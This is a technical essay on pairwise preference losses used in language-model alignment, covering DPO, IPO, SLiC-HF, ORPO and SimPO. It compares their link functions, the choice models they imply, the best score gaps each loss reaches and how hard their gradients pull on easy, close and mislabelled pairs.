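# Why the choice of link function in pairwise preference losses matters

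## Scores, link functions and losses

Preference learning comes late in the training of a language model, when the model can already write fluent answers, and aims to make it write answers people like better. Each training example is a comparison in which a judge sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. In the early work, the judge was a human rater. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a strong language model made the choices in most of the popular current datasets for one large family of methods.

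A pairwise preference loss turns a comparison into a number that training can reduce. It takes the model's current scores for the two answers and returns a penalty, which is small if the preferred answer is well ahead and large if it is behind. The standard formula is based on a model of paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, and its shape comes from the logistic curve in that model. Since 2023 researchers have proposed many other shapes. These differ in what they imply about how people choose and in how strongly a given comparison affects training, but it is not obvious that either difference carries over to the finished model. Lambert thinks the choice among such algorithms matters far less than the starting model and the data.

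### From one choice to a penalty

*SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi et al., 2023) uses about 64,000 records, each containing a Reddit post, two summaries of it, and a rater's choice of the better summary. In a hypothetical record, the post complains about a flatmate who pays the rent late and asks whether to move out. Summary A gives the complaint and the question, summary B gives only the complaint, and the rater picks A. The record does not show how strongly the rater preferred A or whether another rater would agree.

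The model being trained gives each answer a score, say 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B. The score gap z is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's, so z is 1.0 if A is preferred. A link function F turns z into the probability that a judge would pick the preferred answer over the rejected one. F must increase with z. Swapping the two answers changes the sign of z and must also swap their probabilities, so F(−z) = 1 − F(z) and F(0) = 1/2.

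In the Bradley-Terry model every answer has a positive strength, and a judge picks A over B with probability a/(a + b), where a and b are the two strengths. Write each strength as the exponential of a score, divide top and bottom by the exponential of A's score, and the result depends on the gap alone:

F(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

The logistic curve turns a score gap of 1.0 into a probability of 0.73 that the higher-scoring item is preferred. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the gaps and probabilities unchanged, so the scores have no natural zero.

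*Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) treats the logistic link as a special case of a general model in which the preference probability is a function of the score gap. In any such model, two of the comparisons among three answers determine the third, because score gaps add up. If the first answer beats the second with probability 0.99 and the second beats the third with probability 0.02, the logistic link implies that the first beats the third with probability 0.67. Lowering the 0.99 to 0.98 reduces the 0.67 to 0.50, and the paper studies this kind of sensitivity to near-certain preferences. With the same original two probabilities, a linear link, F(z) = (1 + z)/2 for gaps between −1 and 1, implies 0.51 for the third comparison instead of 0.67.

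The loss comes from maximum likelihood, the principle of choosing the scores that make the observed choices most probable. For one record the model's probability of what the rater actually did is F(z). For many independent records it is the product of all the F(z). Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and flipping the sign turns a quantity to maximise into one to minimise. Each record then contributes

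−log F(z) = log(1 + exp(−z))

which is the logistic loss, or Bradley-Terry loss. Lambert notes that both ways of writing it circulate. The flatmate record, with its gap of 1.0, costs 0.31. Had the model scored the two summaries equally, the cost would be 0.69, and with the scores the wrong way round 1.31. At a gap of 4 the cost is about 0.02. It never reaches zero.

Lambert points out that maximising the average probability of the observed choices is a different objective from maximising their average log-probability. Suppose both objectives use the same link and 73% of raters prefer A. The average of −log F(z) is lowest when the model predicts 73%, but the average of F(z) is highest when it predicts 100%. A loss is called proper if its average is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true one, as it is for −log F(z).

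### Where the scores come from

Such losses have two main uses. The older one is to train a reward model, a separate model that only scores answers. Lambert describes the usual design as a language model with a small added linear layer that converts its internal state at the end of the answer into a single number. Engineers usually train this model on the comparisons with the logistic loss for one pass through the data, to avoid overfitting. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model that writes the answers so that the reward model gives them high scores.

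The other use is direct alignment, which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The score then has to come from the language model's own probabilities. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows how to derive this score so that training has the same objective as reinforcement learning.

Their derivation starts from the reinforcement-learning objective. Write P(y) for the trained model's probability of answer y to a given prompt, P_ref(y) for the probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting point, and r(y) for the reward. Training should make the reward high without taking the model far from the reference. So it maximises the average, over answers that the trained model writes, of

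r(y) − β log( P(y)/P_ref(y) )

The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and the constant β sets the price of moving away. Dividing by −β turns the problem into minimising the average of

log( P(y) / [P_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)] )

The expression in square brackets is nearly a probability distribution over answers, except that it does not sum to one. Call its sum over all possible answers Z, and divide by it. What remains to minimise is the KL divergence between P and the rescaled distribution, apart from a term in Z that P cannot affect. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the best model is

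P(y) = P_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log( P(y)/P_ref(y) ) + β log Z

Computing Z would require an infeasible sum over every possible answer, but DPO doesn't need its value. Z depends only on the prompt, which the two answers in a record share, so β log Z appears in both rewards and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. This leaves β log(P(y)/P_ref(y)) as the DPO score of an answer, and the score gap is the difference between two such terms. Putting that gap into the logistic loss gives the DPO loss.

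Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −50 and the rejected one −40, and after some training these become −48 and −43. The preferred answer has gained 2 and the rejected one has lost 3, so with β at 0.1 the score gap is 0.5 and the predicted probability is 0.62. The model now ranks the pair correctly by its DPO score, but it is still about 150 times more likely to write the rejected answer than the preferred one. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, found that such cases are common. After DPO training, the preferred answer had the higher average log-probability per token (a token is a word or piece of a word) in only about half of the training records.

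Z cancels in any loss that depends on the two rewards only through their difference, including the logistic loss. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used this in *Generalized Preference Optimization* to build a family of methods that apply a suitable loss function f to the gap z between DPO scores. The ideal solution is the same model that reinforcement learning would reach with a reward that minimises f on the same comparisons. Their main condition on f is that it slopes downwards at z = 0, so that training on a tied pair raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other's.

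Every method so far gives each answer a single score that doesn't depend on the answer it is compared with. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, list this among the approximations behind the standard approach. Such scores cannot represent circular preferences, and Tang and colleagues argue that in general a model should read both answers together. Zhao and colleagues trained both kinds of model on the summary data. The model that read both summaries together agreed with 73.23% of held-out human choices, compared with 71.34% for the model that scored each summary alone. The difference is modest, and the comparison is loose because they trained the second model to label single summaries "Good" or "Bad" rather than with a loss on the score gap.

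### The losses in one notation

In the table below, z is always the gap between the scores in the second column, n is the number of tokens in the answer, and p, the n-th root of P, is a typical probability per token. The first column gives the name of the alignment method where one exists, and otherwise the name of the loss shape.

| Method or loss | Score of an answer | Penalty on the score gap z | Additional term |
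|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (logistic) | β log(P/P_ref) | log(1 + exp(−z)) | none |
| IPO (squared) | β log(P/P_ref) | (z − 1)² | none |
| Exponential | β log(P/P_ref) | exp(−z) | none |
| Truncated squared | β log(P/P_ref) | max(0, 1 − z)² | none |
| Savage | β log(P/P_ref) | 1/(1 + exp(z))² | none |
| SLiC-HF (hinge) | log P | max(0, δ − z) | −λ log P of a target answer |
| ORPO (logistic) | log(p/(1 − p)) | λ log(1 + exp(−z)) | −log p of the preferred answer |
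| SimPO (logistic with margin) | (β/n) log P | log(1 + exp(−(z − γ))) | none |

The first five rows follow Tang and colleagues, who took the exponential, truncated squared and Savage losses from older work on classification and found no alignment method that used them. AdaBoost, an algorithm for combining weak classifiers, uses the exponential loss. Tang and colleagues describe their family of losses as convex, but the Savage loss is not convex because it levels off at 1 for badly misordered pairs.

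The penalty in IPO (Identity Preference Optimization) is zero at a gap of 1 and grows on both sides of it. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) gives the usual formula, which is the squared distance between the gap in log-ratios, without β, and a constant target 1/(2τ). Setting β = 2τ in the table recovers that formula up to a constant factor. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) writes the target as 1/(2β), so its β is half the one in the table. With β at 0.1, its target for the log-ratio gap is 5, while the table's is 10. Comparing published values of β therefore requires checking which convention each paper uses.

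SLiC-HF (Sequence Likelihood Calibration with Human Feedback) uses a hinge loss, which falls linearly as the preferred answer's lead grows and is zero once the lead reaches a margin δ. The score is the log-probability, without a reference model. Instead, an ordinary fine-tuning term, which raises the probability of a target answer, keeps the model near its starting point. Zhao and colleagues set δ to 1.0, though *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, notes that it can also vary with the prompt.

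### Three choices that often travel together

SLiC-HF is also the clearest case of one name being used for two different methods. Tang and colleagues use "SLiC" in their table for the hinge on the DPO score, which includes the reference model, whereas the original applies the hinge to raw log-probabilities. Comparing DPO with the original therefore changes both the score and the loss, and either could explain a difference in results. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) avoided this in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* by testing three combinations: logistic on the DPO score, hinge on the DPO score, and hinge on the raw log-probability. Only a comparison of the first two isolates the effect of the loss shape.

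Liu and colleagues also separated two roles of β in DPO. In the derivation, β sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model, while in the loss it is only a scale that determines how large a shift in log-probability counts as a gap of 1. They gave each role its own constant, with defaults of 0.5 for the penalty and 0.05 for the scale.

The link and the loss are harder to tell apart, because a formula such as log(1 + exp(−z)) contains both. *Composite Binary Losses* (Reid and Williamson, 2010) supplies the theory for separating them. It defines a composite loss as a proper loss on probabilities combined with a link between probabilities and scores, and works out which losses split in this way. Write q for the predicted probability of the choice that the judge made. DPO uses the penalty −log q and gets q from the logistic curve. The Savage loss uses the same curve but the penalty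 (1 − q)². IPO also uses (1 − q)², up to a factor of four, but gets q from the straight line (1 + z)/2. DPO and Savage therefore share a link, and Savage and IPO share a penalty. The hinge loss does not split this way, because the score gap that minimises it shows which answer most judges prefer but not what proportion of them prefer it.

When a preference model gives each answer a single score, its link function is an assumption about people and can be wrong. The model's score gaps are differences between these scores, so they have to add up across pairs. This is why the logistic curve and the straight line gave 0.67 and 0.51 for the same third comparison. The link matters less for a classifier that can score every case separately, because any invertible link can then express any probability, and a poor choice mainly makes optimisation less convenient. For such a classifier, Williamson,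 Vernet and Reid (2016) are right that the proper loss controls the statistical properties and that the link is "essentially just a parametrisation".

ORPO, or Odds Ratio Preference Optimization, keeps the logistic curve and changes the score. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) wanted to make preference learning part of ordinary fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned a small model on preferred answers only, the probability of the rejected answers rose too, so they added a term that contrasts the two. They average the log-probability over the tokens of an answer and take the exponential to get p. The score is the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), and the score gap goes into the same logistic loss as in DPO. If p is 0.5 for the preferred answer and 0.4 for the rejected one, the odds are 1 and 0.67, the gap is 0.41 and the penalty is 0.51. For small p the log-odds are almost equal to log p, but near 1 they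 grow faster. Values of 0.9 and 0.8 give a gap of 0.81, twice the gap for 0.5 and 0.4. ORPO has no reference model and no β, although Gorbatovski and colleagues later put a β back in as a multiplier on the log-odds. In their larger models, Hong and colleagues gave the preference term a weight λ of 0.1 to 0.25, against 1 for the fine-tuning term.

SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization) scores an answer by β times its average log-probability per token, again without a reference model. Meng and colleagues chose the average because it is close to what guides a model when it writes. They avoided the sum because longer answers tend to have lower total log-probability, so training on it forces up the probability of long answers whenever the preferred one is long. When they removed the division by length from SimPO, the model wrote longer and worse text. *RainbowPO* (2024), which restates several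 of these methods in a common notation, points out that ORPO divides by length too. Gorbatovski and colleagues remark that SimPO resembles a method with a uniform reference model, one that gives every token the same probability. Such a reference adds the same constant to every per-token average, and the constant cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The averaging also explains why Meng and colleagues recommend a β between 2.0 and 2.5, which is 40 to 50 times the 0.05 that Liu and colleagues used on unaveraged log-probabilities.

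SimPO's second change is the margin γ, for which Meng and colleagues recommend values between 0.5 and 1.5. They write it into the choice probability, as F(z − γ), and compare it to the home advantage in sporting uses of the Bradley-Terry model. The comparison does not quite work, because home advantage is settled before the match, whereas the margin always handicaps whichever answer won. If two answers have equal scores and γ = 1, the formula gives each a 27% chance of beating the other. That leaves a 46% chance that neither wins, but the records contain no ties. The margin is better understood as part of the loss than as a description of how a judge chooses. It makes the loss require a larger lead than the Bradley-Terry likelihood would.

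The term "link function" is used in several ways. Statisticians usually reserve it for the map from probabilities to scores and call F the inverse link, which differs only in direction. Gheshlaghi Azar et al. introduce a further function, Ψ, which acts on the preference probability itself, and obtain IPO by setting Ψ to the identity. Lambert gives the log-odds function for Ψ, which leads back to DPO. Some work on direct alignment causes more serious confusion by using "link function" for the map between the ratio P/P_ref and the reward. In DPO that map is β times the logarithm, and it comes from the KL penalty. A different penalty for departing from the reference model would produce a different map, and therefore a different score, without changing F, the assumption about how judges choose.

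## What each loss assumes about how people choose

Suppose a hundred raters compare the two summaries of the flatmate post and 75 pick summary A. Most of the losses described so far turn that 75% into a score gap whose size depends on the loss. Each size reflects a different assumption about why the other 25 raters picked B.

### Fixed values and random errors

The standard account goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who proposed in 1927 that people compare things through noisy impressions. Economists call the general idea random utility. Each answer has a fixed value, but a rater perceives that value plus a random error, and picks whichever answer seems better at the time. With u for the values and e for the errors, A wins if

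u_A + e_A > u_B + e_B

or, rearranged, if e_B − e_A is smaller than u_A − u_B. The chance of this depends on the gap between the values and on the distribution of the difference between the errors. The link function F is the cumulative distribution function of that difference, so F(z) is the probability that the difference falls below z. Choosing a link therefore amounts to choosing a kind of noise.

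Thurstone chose normal noise. The difference between two independent normal errors is also normal, and its variance is the sum of theirs. If every answer has the same error variance, a suitable choice of units gives F(z) = Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Statisticians call this the probit link, and the model Thurstone-Mosteller. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) also covers the case where the variance differs between answers, which could happen if, say, raters find long technical answers harder to judge than short ones. The model must then divide the gap by a standard deviation specific to the pair, and no single link function can describe the choices. Thurstone treated the normal shape as provisional, and Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, quotes him suggesting that researchers try triangular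 and other distributions.

The Bradley-Terry model follows from noise with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* gives a short derivation in which an answer's perceived value is V = u + e, where e is standard Gumbel noise. Then exp(−V) has the same distribution as the waiting time for a random event that happens at an average rate of exp(u). The answer with the highest perceived value has the shortest waiting time. If two such events have rates a and b, the first event happens before the second with probability a/(a + b), which is the Bradley-Terry formula.

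Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, recount Thompson and Singh's (1967) psychological argument for this kind of noise. In this argument, an impression arises from many small stimuli. If the person averages them, the impression is approximately normal and Thurstone's model follows. If only the strongest stimulus counts, the impression has one of three extreme-value distributions, of which the Gumbel is the most important, and all three lead to Bradley-Terry. It is hard to say which process is closer to what happens when someone reads two summaries.

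Pairwise data cannot show whether the noise in raters' judgments is Gumbel. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), which trains a reward model to output a distribution over ratings, describes Bradley-Terry as the special case in which quality scores have Gumbel noise. Gumbel noise is sufficient for the pairwise formula but not necessary. Yellott showed that independent errors reproduce Bradley-Terry on pairs whenever their difference has a logistic distribution, which is also true of some non-Gumbel errors. For example, if the perceived strengths of three answers follow independent exponential distributions with means 2, 1 and 1, the logarithm of each strength is a fixed value plus noise. The first answer then beats either of the others two times in three, as in Bradley-Terry. But when raters pick the best of all three, they choose the first 53% of the time, compared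 with 50% under Gumbel noise.

The straight-line link assumes that the difference between the errors is uniform between −1 and 1, which gives F(z) = (1 + z)/2 inside that range, 0 below it and 1 above it. Two independent errors with the same distribution cannot produce a uniform difference, because the characteristic function (Fourier transform) of their difference is a squared magnitude and so never negative, whereas that of the uniform distribution, sin(t)/t, is negative for some t. The noise therefore has to be in the comparison rather than in the separate answers. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) places the noise in the comparison from the start, and lists Laplace and Student-t noise as further options beside the logistic and normal.

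All these links share a restriction that *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls strong stochastic transitivity. If most raters prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, the majority for A over C must be at least as large as the larger of those two majorities. Changing the noise distribution cannot remove this restriction, so none of these links can represent a cycle of majorities.

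### What Luce's axiom adds

In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived the Bradley-Terry formula from a condition on choices themselves, without mentioning noise. Luce's choice axiom says that when some options are removed, the probabilities of the remaining ones grow in proportion. If people choose coffee twice as often as tea when milk is also on offer, they must still do so when it isn't. Each option's probability in the full set can then serve as its strength, and when only two options with strengths a and b remain, the first is chosen with probability a/(a + b).

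For pairs, the axiom implies that odds multiply. If 75% of raters prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C, both odds are 3 to 1, so the odds for A over C are 9 to 1, or 90%. Thurstone's normal model gives 91%. The straight line gives 100%, because it adds the two 25-point margins to 50%. Yellott recalls that a table in Luce's own book showed almost identical pairwise predictions from the axiom and from normal noise, and Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually fit real data about equally well.

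The axiom is a much stronger claim for larger sets. The standard objection, which Fang and colleagues mention, is the red bus/blue bus problem. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to take the car or a red bus, and the company adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. The axiom implies that the car's share falls from a half to a third, but one would expect it to stay at a half while the buses divide the rest. The same objection applies to a set of answers containing two near-copies. Yellott found a weaker condition that only Gumbel noise satisfies among models with independent, identically distributed errors. It requires that the shares stay the same when every option is duplicated the same number of times, such as when one cup each of coffee, tea and milk becomes three of each. These issues do not affect a loss on pairs, but they matter for methods that learn from rankings of several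 answers.

The logistic link can also be justified without psychology. Hamilton and colleagues describe a derivation from entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Among all tables of win probabilities in which each team's expected number of wins equals its actual number, the Bradley-Terry table has the highest entropy, so in this sense it adds the least information beyond the data. They also show that Bradley-Terry follows if a team's total number of wins contains all the information in the results about its strength. Both arguments suit tournaments, in which a team plays many matches, but are less persuasive for preference datasets, where an answer may appear in only one comparison.

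### The gap that minimises each loss

A loss need not come with a story about noise, but its shape fixes a score gap for every split of opinion. Let p be the share of raters who prefer A, and z the score of A minus the score of B. A rater who picks A contributes f(z) to the loss. For a rater who picks B the preferred answer is the other one, so the gap changes sign and the contribution is f(−z). The average is

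p f(z) + (1 − p) f(−z)

At the minimum of a smooth loss the slope of this average is zero, which means that

p/(1 − p) = f′(−z)/f′(z)

For the logistic loss, the slope f′(z) is −1/(1 + exp(z)), so the ratio on the right is exp(z) and the best gap is ln(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds. For the exponential loss, the ratio is exp(2z), so the best gap is half the log-odds. The squared loss has slope 2(z − 1), so the ratio is (1 + z)/(1 − z) and the best gap is 2p − 1. For the probit loss, −log Φ(z), the best gap satisfies Φ(z) = p because the logarithmic penalty is proper. Among the other losses that Tang and colleagues listed, the truncated squared loss also gives 2p − 1, and the Savage loss gives the log-odds.

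With a margin of 1, the hinge loss has the same best gap, 1, whether 51% or 99% of raters prefer A. If p is the fraction who prefer A, the average loss for a gap z between −1 and 1 is 1 − (2p − 1)z, which is a straight line. When p is above one half, the average loss falls until the corner at z = 1 and rises beyond it. When p is below one half, the best gap is −1, and when p is exactly one half, every gap from −1 to 1 is equally good.

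| Best score gap | p = 0.6 | p = 0.75 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.41 | 1.10 | 2.20 | 4.60 |
| Probit | 0.25 | 0.67 | 1.28 | 2.33 |
| Exponential | 0.20 | 0.55 | 1.10 | 2.30 |
| Squared | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Hinge, margin 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Two rows that differ only by a constant factor make the same assumption about people, because β can absorb the factor. For example, the exponential loss makes the same assumption as the logistic loss, and using it with a β of 0.1 gives the same ideal model as using DPO with a β of 0.2. The ratio of the logistic gap to the probit gap is also nearly constant over much of the range, at 1.60 for p = 0.6, 1.63 for 0.75 and 1.71 for 0.9. It grows more near unanimity, reaching 1.98 at 0.99 and 2.24 at 0.999. Telling logistic and probit apart therefore requires pairs on which nearly everyone agrees, and enough judgements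 of each pair to distinguish 99% from 99.9%.

The squared loss differs from the logistic loss in more than scale, though again mostly when agreement is high. In the convention used here, the squared loss with a β of 0.05 matches DPO with a β of 0.1 on nearly tied pairs. The table below shows how far each loss would move the log-probability ratio between the two answers from its starting value at these values of β.

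| Ideal shift in the log-ratio | p = 0.6 | p = 0.75 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, β = 0.1 | 4.1 | 11.0 | 22.0 | 46.0 |
| Squared, β = 0.05 | 4.0 | 10.0 | 16.0 | 19.6 |

The two losses are close up to a 75% majority. At 90%, DPO would make A about 3.5 billion times more likely relative to B than it was under the reference model, while the squared loss would make it about 9 million times more likely. Both figures assume that the model can set the gap for this pair freely and trains until the loss stops falling.

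With many pairs, the gaps between scores have to add up, so the assumption about how people choose matters. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, state the formal condition that some model in the class being trained must attain the best gap on every pair at once. They note that this is natural for the logistic loss if choices follow Bradley-Terry, and for the squared loss if the choice probability is 0.5 plus half the difference in reward. Using one loss with the other's choice model breaks the condition. In the example of the 75%, 75% and 90% majorities, which fits Bradley-Terry exactly, the logistic loss is minimized by gaps of 1.10, 1.10 and 2.20, which add up. The squared loss is minimized by gaps of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, but no three scores have those differences, so the model can't fit all three gaps exactly.

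Reid and Williamson proved a general version of these calculations. If a smooth loss penalises a pair by the same curve f whichever answer wins, then the only link that reads its scores as correct probabilities is

F(z) = f′(−z) / (f′(−z) + f′(z))

They add that any other link would give inconsistent probabilities, except when the curve has flat stretches. The formula also shows why the hinge doesn't estimate probabilities. They approximated the hinge with a family of smooth curves, and as these sharpen towards a corner, the formula gives a probability close to one half for every gap between −1 and 1.

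### Does any loss fit any choice model?

A theorem in *DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) appears to contradict all this. They prove that any strictly increasing loss curve can go with any strictly increasing link. (They measure the gap in the opposite direction, so their increasing curves are decreasing here.) They conclude, under the heading "The human choice model vanishes", that designers of preference losses can ignore how people choose and concentrate on the curves that matter for training.

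The proof uses the fact that a proper loss has two parts. Let q be the predicted probability that A wins, g(q) the penalty if A does win and h(q) the penalty if B wins. For the average penalty to be lowest at q = p, whatever p is, the slopes must satisfy

h′(q) = −g′(q) × q/(1 − q)

For the logarithmic penalty, g(q) = −log q, this gives h(q) = −log(1 − q), but the equation has a solution for any decreasing g. Given any decreasing loss curve f and any increasing link F, we can therefore define g(q) as the value of f at the gap that F maps to q, and solve for h. Together, g and h form a strictly proper loss. The theorem is correct, and it does not require f to be convex.

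However, h is generally a different curve, and ordinary preference training never uses it. Each record lists the winner first, and training applies the penalty f. When raters disagree about a pair, training therefore applies f(z) to some records and f(−z) to the others, which is the case that Reid and Williamson's formula covers.

Suppose a designer combines the logistic curve with the straight-line link, and raters do follow the straight line, with 75% preferring A. The correct gap z is then 0.5. At that gap, the 75% push z upwards with a force of 0.75 × 0.378 = 0.283. The curve h that the theorem constructs has a slope of 1.133 there, so the other 25% push z downwards with an equal force of 0.25 × 1.133 = 0.283. Standard training uses the logistic curve for those 25% as well. Its slope there is only 0.622, so the downward force is 0.156, and z keeps growing until it reaches the log-odds,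 1.10. The scores are then the ones Bradley-Terry implies, regardless of the link the designer intended.

The theorem permits a designer to match a chosen curve to a chosen link by using two penalties, one for when A wins and one for when B wins. That would make sense if the labels A and B meant something, for instance if A always came from the new model and B from the old one. If the labels are arbitrary, swapping them should not change the penalty, and this requirement restores the single curve and its single link. A loss can be used for training without a choice model, but a model trained in the ordinary way does not necessarily recover people's values under whichever choice model one prefers. Zhou and colleagues match each loss to one link in the special case they call canonical, where the logarithmic loss goes with the logistic curve and the squared loss with the clipped straight line.

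Zhou and colleagues' choice model is more general than random utility in that raters may decline to choose. It is derived from axioms about preferences. Under the main axiom, if A beats B at least as clearly as D beats E, and B beats C at least as clearly as E beats G, then A beats C at least as clearly as D beats G. Older proofs of this kind needed options at every intermediate level of preference, which a finite set of answers does not have. Zhou and colleagues fill the gaps with lotteries that show the rater one of two answers at random. The resulting link still depends on a difference in values, but F(z) + F(−z) may be less than 1. The shortfall is the share of raters who abstain, perhaps because the two answers are too different to compare.

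One defence of the margin in SimPO interprets the probability it leaves unassigned as the share of raters who abstain. This interpretation is coherent, but minimising the usual SimPO loss does not fit the abstention model. Suppose that the margin is 1, that abstaining raters leave no record and that 75% of the rest prefer A. Under the abstention model, the value gap is 0.76, with 44% of all raters choosing A, 15% choosing B and the remainder abstaining. Minimising SimPO's loss on the recorded choices instead gives a gap of 1.78. A loss built from a single curve always implies a link with F(z) + F(−z) = 1, which leaves no probability for abstention.

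The theorem also requires the curve to be strictly monotone, which excludes losses such as the squared loss in IPO, whose penalty rises again once the gap exceeds 1. Zhou and colleagues consider this exclusion an advantage, since such curves are known to cause trouble in ordinary classification. Yet when raters are divided, IPO's best gap is 2p − 1, so anyone who knows the gap can work out p, which is not true of many of the combinations the theorem admits. The truncated squared loss, which stays at zero beyond a gap of 1, has the same best gap. The rise in IPO's penalty therefore only matters when a gap exceeds 1, for example because other pairs have pushed the scores apart.

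Zhou and colleagues used the extra freedom to test a curve of their own, which equals the exponential loss for most gaps but levels off at a height a for badly misordered pairs. The curve is strictly monotone and not convex, so the theorem allows it with any link. Under the single-curve formula, however, the best gap with a = 6 is half the log-odds only when p is below 0.9. Above 0.9 there is no best gap, because the average loss keeps falling as the gap grows. A 91% majority therefore has the same effect as a unanimous one. With a = 3, this happens from p = 0.69 upwards. Non-convexity alone does not cause this, since the Savage loss is also non-convex and still recovers the log-odds for every p strictly between 0 and 1.

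Losing this information did not obviously make the trained models worse. In a small experiment with the openly available language model Gemma 2 2B, an AI judge compared models trained with the new curve against one trained with the exponential loss. The new curve won 44.6% of comparisons with a = 10, 54.5% with a = 6 and 53.0% with a = 3, averaged over two runs. Differences this small from two runs are weak evidence, and Zhou and colleagues call the experiment a toy. Still, the two settings that discard the most information about the size of majorities did better than the one that discards the least, which suggests that estimating p accurately and producing answers a judge prefers are separate goals.

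## How hard each loss pulls on easy, close and mislabelled pairs

The best gap for a pair is the gap training would reach if it ran long enough and could set that gap freely. In practice, training passes over the data once or a few times, and every record changes weights that all records share. How far one record moves those weights depends on the slope of the loss at the record's current gap.

By the chain rule, the gradient of a record's loss with respect to the weights is f′(z) times the gradient of z. Losses that use the same score share the gradient of z and differ only in the slope f′(z), which is a single number. Training widens the gap if the slope is negative and narrows it if the slope is positive. For the logistic loss, the slope is minus the probability that the model assigned to the choice the rater did not make. The table gives the slopes for β = 1, where the gap in scores equals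 the gap in log-ratios.

| Loss | Slope f′(z) | z = −5 | z = 0 | z = 1 | z = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | −1/(1 + exp(z)) | −0.993 | −0.5 | −0.27 | −0.007 |
| Hinge, margin 1 | −1 below the margin, 0 above | −1 | −1 | corner | 0 |
| Squared | 2(z − 1) | −12 | −2 | 0 | +8 |
| Truncated squared | 2(z − 1) below 1, 0 above | −12 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Exponential | −exp(−z) | −148 | −1 | −0.37 | −0.007 |
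| Probit | −φ(z)/Φ(z) | −5.19 | −0.80 | −0.29 | −0.0000015 |
| Savage | −2 exp(z)/(1 + exp(z))³ | −0.013 | −0.25 | −0.11 | −0.00009 |

(φ is the normal bell curve and Φ its cumulative form.)

Entries are easier to compare along a row than down a column, because multiplying a loss by a constant changes its whole row, and Adam, a widely used optimiser, largely cancels such constants. Under the logistic loss, a record at −5 pulls about twice as hard as a tied one, and no record can pull more than twice as hard. The hinge gives both the same pull. Under the squared loss the ratio is 6, and it grows linearly as the gap becomes more negative. Probit behaves similarly for negative gaps, with a ratio of 6.5. The exponential loss has a ratio of 148. Under the Savage loss, the pull peaks at 0.30 when the gap is −0.69 and weakens at more negative gaps, so a record at −5 pulls about a twentieth as hard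 as a tied one.

On the right of the table, where the gap is already large, the logistic, exponential, probit and Savage losses keep widening it, but more and more weakly. The hinge and truncated squared losses stop widening it, and the squared loss narrows it. At a gap of 5, the squared loss pulls the answers back together four times as hard as it pushes a tied pair apart. Tang and colleagues therefore expect losses that stop or reverse to hold the model closer to the reference at a given β. The difference matters most for unanimous pairs, where the logistic loss keeps widening the gap however large it gets.

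### Hard pairs and wrong labels

A gap of −5 can mean that the model has not yet learned a difficult pair, or that the label is wrong. The loss should pull hard in the first case and weakly in the second. *Pairwise AUC Optimization Needs Corrective Power* (2026), which covers training classifiers to rank positive cases above negative ones, assumes the first case. It favours the truncated squared loss because its pull grows with the severity of the mistake and vanishes once a pair is safely separated. This is sensible when labels are reliable, but when they are not, it concentrates training on mislabelled pairs. If the model already puts summary A of the flatmate post ahead of B by 5, and a rater clicks the wrong button, the new record enters training with a gap of −5.

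Random label errors can shrink the best gap without changing which response is ahead. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) works out the case in which A is always better and errors flip a share η of the labels. The logistic loss is then lowest at a predicted probability of 1 − η. With a fifth of the labels flipped, the gap settles at 1.39 instead of growing without limit, and A is still ahead. The Savage loss has the same link, so its gap also settles at 1.39 and its fading pull gives no extra protection here. The fading pull can only help when the model cannot average the errors away, for example when each pair has a single label and a flexible model memorises the wrong ones.

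Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, look for losses that random flips cannot mislead. They require f(z) + f(−z) to equal a constant K at every gap. If errors flip a share ε of the labels, the average loss on a pair becomes

(1 − ε) f(z) + ε f(−z) = (1 − 2ε) f(z) + εK

For some losses, flipping labels with probability ε below one half only scales down the expected loss and adds a constant, so the model that was best on clean labels is still best. The sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + exp(z)), has this property, and its slope is −0.25 at zero and −0.007 at both −5 and 5. The ramp loss has it too, with a constant slope between −1 and 1 and zero slope outside that range.

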